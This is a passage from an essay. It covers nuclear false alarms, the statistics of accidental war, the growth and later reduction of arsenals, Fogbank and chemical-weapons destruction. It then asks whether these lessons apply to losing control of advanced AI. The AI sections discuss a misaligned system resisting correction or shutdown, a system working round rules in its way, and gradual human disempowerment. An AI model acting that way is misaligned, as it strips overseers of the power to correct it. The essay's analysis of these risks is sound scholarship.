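The US government ended routine flights with nuclear weapons only after the Thule crash. Two years earlier, another B-52 on airborne alert had collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain. Its four hydrogen bombs fell, and two of them spread plutonium over farmland. The government reduced the flights after that accident but continued them.

### A test that looked like an attack

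On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, at the Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed a huge Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which publishes declassified records of the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president wasn't on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Satellite data showed no missiles, and after six minutes leaders decided against retaliating.

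According to the records, engineers were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The incident is usually blamed on a technician who put a training tape into the wrong computer, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault and that he didn't know whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

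It isn't clear how close the false warning came to reaching the president. Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House national security staff, wrote in 1996 that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received one call reporting 250 missiles and another reporting 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates's account is second-hand, was written 17 years later, and fits badly with what NORAD officers told a senator in December 1979. They said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. If both accounts are right, the officers' doubts took a dangerously long time to reach the White House.

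There had been another false alarm on 3 October, when the Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, with a warning that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), also from the National Security Archive, reports that he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

In March 1980 NORAD's commander wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm. Nine days before his letter, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum (1980), a test at a radar site not yet in service had produced a simulated target that the system treated as real. Two more alarms in June had a different cause. NORAD's computers routinely sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally 000. A faulty 46-cent chip apparently changed some of the zeros to twos, so the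 messages reported 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

NORAD then got its separate test computer, and the command centres set up a continuous telephone conference so that officers could compare what they were seeing.

### Why Sagan sided with Perrow

Sagan gave three reasons for preferring Perrow's theory. First, backups in a complex organisation often share hidden weaknesses, as at Thule. Second, tight coupling spreads a fault before people understand it, as when one simulation appeared at three command centres at once. Third, people inside the organisation have interests that limit what they learn. Sagan argued that after the false alarms, officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or one man's mistake with a tape rather than the design of the system.

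Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that another fault might someday cause another false alarm, but that because people checked the data there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, complained in "A Strawman Speaks Up", his 1994 reply to Sagan's book, that Sagan had turned his group's descriptions of a few unusual organisations into a general theory that it had never proposed.

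The alarms support Sagan's account of how trouble starts and, at least partly, Brown's account of how it stopped. The officers could reject the warning in November because the satellites and radars did not depend on the computer that was running the test. That independent source of information was a real safeguard, but "no chance" was much too strong. The alarm might have come during a crisis, or during a Soviet missile test, when the sensors would have shown something. Soviet officers might also have noticed the American alert and raised their own, which would have looked like confirmation. When reporters asked about this, a US official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

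### What 81 quiet years can show

There has been no accidental nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. Suppose the chance of one is p each year and never changes. The chance of 81 years without one is then (1 − p)⁸¹. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036

So the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance anywhere from almost zero to about 3.6%.

| Chance of accidental nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
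|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |

A record with no such event is only about twice as likely if the yearly chance is 0.1% as it is if the chance is 1%. The record is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two rates, although the difference matters a great deal over 50 years, when the chance of at least one event would be about 5% at the lower rate and 40% at the higher.

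The chance has not been constant. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and 1962 was much more dangerous than most years. Defenders of the system say that the risk has fallen because safeguards have improved, and the engineering case for this is good. Designers added coded locks and explosives that resist fire and impact, the airborne patrols ended, and in 1991 the first President Bush took the bombers off constant alert. But we can't confirm from the record that these changes worked. The 35 years since 1991 are too short a period to rule out a yearly chance as high as about 8%.

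Counting false alarms doesn't improve the estimate, even though people caught every one, as defenders also point out. If people caught 100 out of 100 serious alarms, the chance of missing one could still be about 3%. With 100 alarms in 81 years, or 1.2 a year, the yearly chance could be as high as about 3.7%. If there were 1,000 alarms, the chance of missing each one could be at most about 0.3%, but there would be ten times as many a year, so the yearly limit would be the same.

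People have caught false alarms in different ways. They had independent sensors in 1979 but relied on one man in a car at Volk Field. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was wrong, partly because he thought a real attack would be much bigger. One tired person's sound judgement isn't a reason to expect the same result next time. The absence of an accidental war therefore doesn't show that nuclear weapons are under control. That claim has to rest on how well the checks work and how much time people have to use them.

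Governments could give people more time by keeping fewer warheads on high alert. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly estimates of the world's arsenals, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert. Sagan wrote in *On the Brink*, a review of a later book on nuclear accidents, that no sensible goal required keeping more than a thousand American weapons ready for immediate launch. The argument for keeping them ready is that an enemy could destroy missiles in their silos, but it is weaker for a country that also has missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find.

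### How targets and warheads multiplied

A country could have far more warheads than its leaders wanted, even if it guarded every one. The historian David Rosenberg argued in "The Origins of Overkill" (1983) that the United States built up such an excess under President Eisenhower. Rosenberg used navy files that the government opened in 1981 and soon closed again.

William Burr's *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004) summarises the argument that intelligence officers kept finding more targets in the Soviet Union, and the Strategic Air Command used the growing list to ask for more weapons. The supply was growing too, because President Truman had approved three large expansions of production between 1949 and 1952. Planners could then assign weapons to targets that had not previously seemed worth one. The American stockpile grew from just over 2,400 weapons in 1955 to 22,229 in 1961, according to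 the National Security Archive, as quoted by Motherboard. The Archive also reports that a 1956 Strategic Air Command study listed over 1,200 cities, with 179 aiming points in Moscow alone.

Planning rules raised the number of weapons. The high command wanted at least a 75% chance that a weapon would reach each target, but the first combined war plan averaged 85%, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*. If each weapon has an even chance of getting through, two weapons give a 75% chance that at least one arrives, and three give 87.5%. Raising the chance from 75% to 85% therefore takes 50% more weapons.

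The plan also set a high standard for damage. Burr reports that, by this standard, destroying a city like Nagasaki would have taken three 80-kiloton weapons, though a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki in 1945. In *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (2004), Burr presents Lynn Eden's finding that the planners counted damage from blast but not from the fires that would follow, and so asked for more weapons than they needed.

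The number of weapons a country wanted also depended on what they were for. Leitenberg (2026) explains that cities stay where they are and their number hardly changes, so a government that only wants to threaten cities can work out how many weapons are enough. Weapons aimed at other weapons have no such limit. Two countries might each want 200 weapons for the other's cities and two more for every weapon the other has. If the first has 100, the second wants 400. The first then wants 1,000, and the second wants 2,200. If each wanted only half a weapon for every enemy weapon, both would be satisfied at 400. In general, if each wants c weapons for cities and k for each enemy weapon, both can stop at c/(1 − k), but only if k is less than 1.

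Real governments have budgets, so their stockpiles don't grow forever. The American build-up also responded to estimates of Soviet forces rather than their actual size. The United States had already ordered hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the time satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful, far fewer than the US Air Force had thought.

### Could Eisenhower have stopped it?

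In 1958, after a briefing on a plan to hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, Eisenhower said there was a limit to the devastation people could endure. He asked for a study of smaller attacks. But the 1960 plan, SIOP-62, could send more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The head of the Marine Corps complained that it treated all the communist countries alike, including any that had stayed out of the war. Eisenhower's administration approved the plan, although he said it frightened the devil out of him.

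Rosenberg called it "an American Schlieffen Plan". He concluded that Eisenhower could not change the course of events because the Strategic Air Command had become too powerful and independent. This is close to what Winner meant by reverse adaptation, since the available weapons did a lot to determine how the country planned to use them.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in 1959 the navy argued for a much smaller force, most of it on 45 submarines, that could destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres. The navy would have gained from this, just as the Air Force gained from the long target list. Officials considered the smaller force and rejected it as too risky, which fits Melman's view that men are captives only of other men. Eisenhower could have overruled the generals, but he would have had to take the blame if the smaller force had failed to deter a war.

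President Kennedy's advisers wanted more choice, but one insider described the revised plan they got as "five choices for massive retaliation". Burr writes that the basic options changed little until the late 1970s. Presidents of both parties had wanted a more flexible plan for most of that time, which suggests they had only partial control over it.

### The cuts, and the count in 2026

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. SIPRI's estimate for January 2026 is 12,187, about 83% lower. Governments got rid of most of the stockpile even though it was large, long-established and profitable for many people.

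The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms control treaties with allowing these reductions. The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical, noting that the great majority of the cuts came in the 1990s, despite what officials say about later agreements. The end of the Cold War probably mattered more than any one treaty. In 1991 President Bush withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev soon announced similar cuts. Treaties mainly limited missiles, bombers and the warheads on them, and didn't require either side to dismantle the warheads it removed. But they let each side check what the other was doing, which made further cuts less risky.

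Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations.

Planners resisted some of the deeper cuts. The Nautilus Institute (2001) describes a 1993 study by US Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command. The study penalized cuts for each target that could no longer be hit, so large cuts were almost bound to look unjustifiable. Targets could therefore still limit reductions even after the government of the targeted country had changed.

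The fall has now nearly stopped. These are the world totals from SIPRI (2026):

| Warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In military stockpiles | 9,614 | 9,745 | +131 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantling | 2,627 | 2,442 | −185 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 | −54 |

The total fell only because the United States and Russia dismantled retired warheads. The number available for use rose, and the number of those deployed on missiles and at bomber bases rose from 3,912 to 4,012. One year's change may not show a trend. Most of the increase in stockpiles is Russian, but SIPRI still describes the Russian stockpile as relatively stable, so part of the increase may be uncertainty in the estimates. The 2026 total also includes 80 retired French warheads with no corresponding entry in the 2025 table. But SIPRI expects that new warheads will soon be added faster than retired ones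 are dismantled. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. SIPRI counts more than 1,700 deployed warheads for each country, partly because each bomber counted as one warhead under the treaty, however many it could carry.

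The treaty's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV's website. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. So for the treaty's last three years, both countries still had limits to meet, but each had lost much of its ability to check whether the other was meeting them. Satellites can show how many silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads are inside a missile.

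In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump let the treaty expire without accepting, saying he wanted a better one. Russia said it still intended to observe the limits, according to Kommersant's *Гатилов* (2026). Without inspections, other countries have to rely heavily on their own intelligence to judge whether Russia is doing so.

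On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it gave no timetable and that Putin said afterwards nobody would be forced to comply. China has long refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This may be a small opening, though the omission may also mean nothing.

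The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, called the promise "useful but woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). As of December 2026 there were no negotiations. Between Washington and Moscow, that is more a political failure than a technical one, since they wrote, verified and largely kept such treaties for decades. China has never been party to one. Any of the three countries can stop building warheads, but none can make the others stop on its own.

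### Fogbank

Weapons also wear out. The United States has not tested nuclear explosives since 1992, so it keeps old warheads in service by replacing their parts. One of these warheads, the W76, goes on submarine missiles and contains a secret material known as Fogbank. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. Hardly anyone still knew how to make it, because the agency had kept few records from the 1980s and almost all the experts had retired or left. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reports that the old plant was gone too.

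The agency saw the danger early and had a sensible plan, which GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) compares with what it did:

| Plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Build a new plant early enough to fix any problems | The plant opened about a year late |
| Practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime | The agency did not use the pilot plant as planned |
| Consider a substitute material | The agency developed one only at a late stage |

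Fogbank's problems cost $69 million, and the first refurbished W76 was ready in September 2008, a year late. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the schedule for building the plant, so he was responsible for a result he couldn't control.

Even perfect records might not have been enough to reproduce Fogbank. In 2009 Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained that the new Fogbank had failed because its ingredients were too pure. The original process had depended on an impurity in one raw material, which modern cleaning removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered. They had controlled the process well enough to get good results without correctly understanding it, but the same process failed when the ingredients changed.

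Some supporters of new warheads cited Fogbank as evidence that the country couldn't maintain its existing ones indefinitely. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* replies that the agency only had to give the job some emphasis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the audit as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. Both groups oppose new warheads, but the outcome largely supports their view. The agency recovered the process and says the new material is at least as good as the old, as the Center also reports. Still, the knowledge had disappeared, and a country that needed it urgently would have been in trouble.

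The same audit describes a less dramatic failure that may be more common, in which a programme looks under control if judged only by its completion date. The agency finished refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, on schedule in 2008, partly because officials dropped some of the original objectives and cut the number of bombs. It refurbished less than a third of the planned number at almost twice the cost per bomb, and the bombs still didn't meet all the remaining objectives.

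### Destroying the chemical weapons

Getting rid of a weapon entirely can be harder than keeping it. The United States once had nearly 28,000 tonnes of nerve agents and mustard agent, stored in bulk containers, shells, rockets and mines. In the 1960s the army disposed of some chemical weapons by sinking them in old ships. In 1985 Congress ordered it to destroy most of what remained by 1994. The order was part of a bargain that also let the army make a newer kind of chemical weapon, which it later gave up too.

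The US Army finished destroying the country's declared chemical weapons on 7 July 2023, almost 29 years late. It had first expected to spend less than $2 billion, but the work cost about $40 billion.

Part of the delay was technical. An M55 rocket, for example, held nerve agent, explosive and rocket fuel in one thin case, and some of the rockets leaked, so machines had to take them apart behind thick walls. The stockpile was also spread across nine sites, and in 1994 Congress banned moving the weapons between states. The ban protected people along the roads and railways, but each site then needed its own plant, permits and emergency plans.

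Local opposition to the army's plan to burn the weapons caused further delay. In Kentucky, where the Blue Grass depot stood close to houses and a school, residents feared what might come out of the chimney. Craig Williams, a cabinetmaker and Vietnam veteran, organised them and joined with groups near other depots. In 1996 Congress told the Pentagon to look for alternatives and temporarily stopped it from building incinerators in Kentucky and Colorado. Both sites eventually relied mainly on neutralisation, in which workers mix the agent with hot water or a caustic solution. Unlike with smoke, they can hold and test the resulting liquid before it goes anywhere.

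It is hard to say whether this was worth the wait. The other seven sites, most of which used incinerators, had destroyed about 90% of the stockpile by January 2012, without any known deaths in nearby towns. Storing the weapons was also dangerous, which is why the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, urged the army in 1994 to proceed with destroying them. But the residents had not agreed to live beside an experiment, and the army's early promises about cost and time had given them little reason to trust its promises about safety. They eventually got a method that they accepted and that worked.

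The treaty that bans chemical weapons came into force in 1997 and gave the programme another deadline. The United States missed that one too, in 2012, but it couldn't abandon the work unnoticed, because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched the plants at work and checked the number of weapons destroyed. After the United States destroyed its last rocket, the organisation announced that it had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles declared by member countries, 72,304 tonnes in total.

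The destruction of chemical weapons is one of the best examples of people reversing something they had built. It was easier because generals no longer had much use for the weapons. A country with nuclear missiles gained little from old shells full of mustard agent, so few people fought to keep them. Nuclear weapons still have powerful supporters in every country that owns them.

But inspectors can routinely check only what governments declare. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and handed over a stockpile, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons, but according to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury the following year. The American total also leaves out weapons that earlier generations buried and forgot. In 1993 builders digging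 a trench in a Washington, D.C., neighbourhood found shells from the First World War, and the army was still cleaning up the area decades later.

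## How the argument is applied to advanced AI, and where the comparison fails

The shells under Washington were dangerous, but they stayed where soldiers had left them. An AI system can choose its own steps towards a goal, and people can copy it in minutes, so it isn't obvious that we can learn much about AI from the history of waste and weapons. Whether we can depends on which of two claims someone is making.

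One claim is that an AI system may pursue goals its makers can't correct. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. This may leave it with a goal that differs from the one they intended. A capable system with such a goal would have a reason to avoid correction, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off.

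The other claim is that no one may control the spread of AI, even if every system does what its user asks. Companies, governments and households might each adopt AI for good reasons, and together produce a world that nobody chose or can change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

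The older argument mainly supports the claim about AI's spread. The Skolt Sámi could control the snowmobiles they bought, but many families still lost their reindeer. Winner, Hughes and Haff tried to explain how people become dependent on machines that work as intended, and said much less about machines that act against their owners.

### Machines faster than their supervisors

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine can escape people's control without being cleverer than they are, if it acts faster than they can understand what it is doing. People need feedback to control a machine, so an off switch is little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which patients whose muscles work can't stand because they can't sense where their limbs are.

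Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000. After six months the owner has about 7.3 million unsold bottles, but if he checks every week, he finds the problem when he has 280,000. He is much slower than the machine in both cases, but the harm depends on how much damage it can do between checks. A simple limit on stock would protect even a careless owner.

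The argument is stronger where the damage is quick and irreversible. Wiener expected that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring rules didn't match what the country wanted, it might get a winning score with a strategy that the nation would not survive. He concluded that the purpose people put into a machine must be the one they really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

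Kroll and colleagues describe a real example of this kind of imitation. An American health-care program was meant to identify the sickest patients for extra help, but it used the cost of past care to measure illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. It did what its developers had told it to do. Outside researchers found the fault in 2019 and worked with the manufacturer on a version that removed most of the bias. People could therefore correct the system once someone had compared its results with its purpose.

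### Can a program have purposes of its own?

Wiener's main example of a learning machine was a program that played checkers better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied a few months later that a machine "does not possess a will", in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel found that paper level-headed but regretted Wiener's later "obsession with the dangers of automation".

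Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, saw a flaw in Samuel's reasoning. In a remark that Winner quotes, Minsky granted that reliable computers only follow their instructions, but pointed out that the programmer may still not know what will result. Minsky said the programmer might set up an evolving program whose limits are unclear even to him, and so wouldn't deserve full credit or responsibility for what it does. Winner thought Minsky had pleasant surprises in mind, such as a program that plays brilliant checkers. Winner asked what would stop a program nobody understood from developing "a lethal edge", and who would be responsible if it did.

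Minsky was right about this, and Samuel conceded much of the point when he wrote of subsidiary intentions. A system told to finish a job might derive the subsidiary aim of getting round a rule that stands in its way. That aim would come from the programmer's instructions, but it might horrify him. Still, someone who cannot predict a program may be able to stop it. Samuel's program could surprise him, but it could not prevent him from turning off the computer. Only testing can show whether a modern system would try to prevent this.

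### Accidents among obedient machines

Perrow's theory of normal accidents applies even to machines without goals of their own. In a 2018 paper, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that AI will have such accidents because even limited AI systems are often opaque, connected to other systems, and used in fast or competitive settings. An error can spread before anyone detects it. Maas thought some large failures were inevitable, but he used the theory to recommend safer ways of deploying AI.

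The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows what Maas had in mind, although most of the trading programs involved were much simpler than modern AI. American share prices plunged within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. Then a safeguard at a Chicago exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. People couldn't have followed these events as they happened, which supports Maas. But the exchange had set up its safeguard in advance, and the five-second pause helped a great deal.

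Kroll and colleagues also want AI developers to learn from accident research, and they object to treating risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. In their view, harm comes from how people, organisations and machines interact, so making the model more reliable is not enough. This is good advice for most present uses of AI, and it fits what happened at Moerdijk and Los Alamos. But the model's own behaviour may still need separate attention. Unlike a valve, some AI systems might search for gaps in the safety rules, and engineers studying the whole system would need to know if they did.

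### Companies that can't afford to wait

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a different danger in a 2021 essay. In his scenario, companies automate more and more of their decisions because it makes them faster, and they prefer to trade with one another because deals with people take longer. Eventually they form a "production web" that supplies its own needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version that Critch later published with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people can't agree on when to slow down and the companies end up with no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

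This could happen without any company changing its mind. Suppose 5% of an industry has automated its management and the other 95% insists on human review. If the automated companies grow by 7% a year and the others by 2%, the automated ones will make up half the industry after about 62 years. If the automated companies grow by 22% a year instead, it will take about 16. The outcome depends on how large the advantage is and how long it lasts, and people can measure and change both. A tax or a rule that removed the advantage would stop this, but companies might then move abroad, so governments would have to act together.

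One objection is that obedient AI would warn its owners if they were heading for disaster. It probably would, but people would also have to agree on how to act on the warning, which they have failed to do with carbon dioxide emissions. The objection still weakens the argument, because better advice might make agreement easier and AI could help with the bargaining.

Kulveit and colleagues also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a further 50% chance that people will gradually hand over the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. This is his personal judgement, and the story about competing companies doesn't imply any particular number.

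### Six steps to disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to the whole of society. Their case has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because these systems depend on human work and thought.
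3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Harm in one system spreads to the others, because money can buy political influence and governments can shape culture.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may lose the power to affect what happens, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

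The second and most original step concerns how much companies and governments depend on people. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, so companies need people as workers and as customers with money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues use oil states as an example of what happens when this dependence weakens. Governments that live on oil revenue can buy the loyalty of important groups and give less attention to everyone else.

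Norway is a counterexample. It became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably partly because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. This suggests that deliberate control through votes and laws can survive when a state depends less on taxing its citizens' work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as teachers, police officers and soldiers, so it has never faced the situation in step 3.

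The fifth step is that obvious remedies may backfire. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would keep their standard of living, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. This problem is serious but not inevitable, because a country could put the money in a fund whose payments the government had no power to withhold. It would have the best chance of doing so while its voters still had economic power.

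Kulveit and colleagues say the drift could occur even if each AI system follows its own instructions, so making every system obedient would not be enough to prevent it. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how well voting still influences policy. These measurements could also test their theory. If human labour became much less important in some countries but their governments stayed just as responsive to voters, the second step of the theory would look doubtful.

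### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them, which would slow the process down. People who lose their jobs may organise, strike or vote for restrictions. English workers broke machines in the 1810s and 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects many different outcomes rather than one worldwide decline.

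This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats people as spectators, and it resembles what Donges and colleagues said about Haff. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to oppose restrictions, that governments could use AI to prevent unrest, and that cautious countries might fall behind. The writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed them, and according to step 3 of the argument, people would lose that power.

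The strength of the feedback Jedlička describes therefore depends heavily on timing. It could be strong if people organise while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

### States and corporations as artificial agents

In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argued that states and corporations are artificial agents, so people already have some experience of sharing power with them. People built them, but they outlive their members, follow their own procedures and can do things no individual could. They have helped make people much richer and healthier, but have also fought terrible wars. Runciman thought we should ask how states and corporations will use AI, as well as what AI will do by itself.

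Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar argument by Leggett, who called corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett argued that where the law is weak, a company may be legally obliged to harm people if this benefits its shareholders. This claim is probably too strong, since courts usually give directors considerable freedom to decide what is good for a company.

The comparison makes losing control to something people built seem less exotic, but it also gives some grounds for hope. Voters remove governments, courts break up monopolies, and companies that lose too much money go bankrupt. Melman would add that the people who run a corporation are responsible for what it does. The comparison is weakest where control depends on the people inside an institution. A company can do very little if its staff walk out, and an army needs soldiers who are willing to shoot. If AI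 did the work, an institution could keep operating even if the people in it refused to take part.

### How little AI it might take

People usually discuss loss of control as something that a future superintelligence might cause. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose degrees of control to systems far below that level. They define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but wouldn't come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Being in control therefore requires four things:

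- The person or group can set goals and change them.
- There is a working control loop.
- The system has enough possible responses to deal with disturbances, as in Ashby's law.
- The goals of its parts fit the goals of the whole.

AI can interfere with any of these without taking control of anything. For example, a court aims to decide cases on good evidence. If people flood it with fake evidence made by AI, the judges may be unable to keep up, even though every AI system did what its user wanted. In Ashby's terms, the number of disturbances has grown faster than the number of responses.

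Chin and colleagues add that whether a system is under control depends on whose control we mean and at what level. A company might have complete control over its chatbot while its customers lose control of their personal data. A person could lose control of one task but keep control of their life. This distinction helps separate the two claims about AI, since people could correct every system and still fail to get what they want from the world.

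But the definition is very broad. By this standard, a farmer who loses his crop to drought has lost some control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses are not new. Citing their conclusion as evidence that an AI catastrophe has begun would therefore be misleading. It is more useful for finding out what has gone wrong in a particular case. The court could limit how much evidence each side submits, or require witnesses to vouch for it in person.

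### The case for a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in detail to fears about AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its effects will probably take decades to unfold. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

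"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing better AI, turning it into products, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last stage is usually slow. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Hospitals and other organisations where mistakes can cause serious harm have even more reason to be careful.

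Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A clever system can do little harm if nobody gives it access to money, weapons or important computers. People don't have to make it perfectly trustworthy either, because they can restrict its permissions, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other hazardous technology. As AI takes over more tasks, more human jobs may consist of supervising it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than confine powerful AI to a few companies, because doing so could create a single point of failure.

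AI's abilities have improved very quickly since 2025, but invention is distinct from adoption, so this alone doesn't refute the argument that adoption will be slow. Still, AI may spread faster than electricity did, because it reaches people through computers and phones they already own. AI companies can also use it in their own research without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to change. Companies have a strong incentive to give a useful system more access than is wise.

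Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee control. CFCs and PFAS spread over decades, but people didn't know about the harm or didn't respond to it. Slow adoption is safer only if someone is watching for harm and has the power to change course.

### Control that no one person has

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, questions what losing control would mean. In an essay for the Internet Governance Project, he distinguishes three kinds of control. The first is self-regulation by a person or machine, such as a missile homing in on a target. The second is the coordination of millions of people through laws, prices and languages, although no individual directs them. The third is government intervention when enough people dislike the results. On this view, the lack of a single controller is normal, and AI is one more part of a system that people already control collectively.

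Mueller argues that AI can't become a rival because machines don't have values and must be told what to pursue. They also depend on people for energy and materials, can't reproduce themselves physically, and have an off switch. If a drone kills the wrong people, he holds those who programmed and deployed it responsible. He adds that nuclear weapons are much more dangerous than AI and that people have controlled them through treaties and other institutions.

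Mueller is right that talk of "AI" can hide the people who profit from it, and that self-sufficient machines would need mines, power stations and chip factories. But a system can be hard to correct without being alive. Chin and colleagues treat anything that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way as having goals, whether or not it is conscious. An off switch is less useful once many organisations depend on a system, or when strangers have copies of it. The nuclear record is weaker support than he suggests, because 81 years without an accidental nuclear war could have happened even if the yearly risk were fairly high.

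*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts Winner's objection that knowing who shaped a technology isn't enough to predict its effects. For example, the military paid for much early work on computers, but people who opposed the military found their own uses for computers.

Winner had also considered the idea that a society can control itself without anyone understanding the whole. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that this works if each important interest has a watchdog and changes come in small steps. Winner asked what would happen if changes came too fast, or if the "invisible hand" produced harm instead of harmony. Much of the dispute about AI is about whether these conditions will hold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have time to adjust, while Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken those institutions as it spreads.

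### Waste, warheads and model weights

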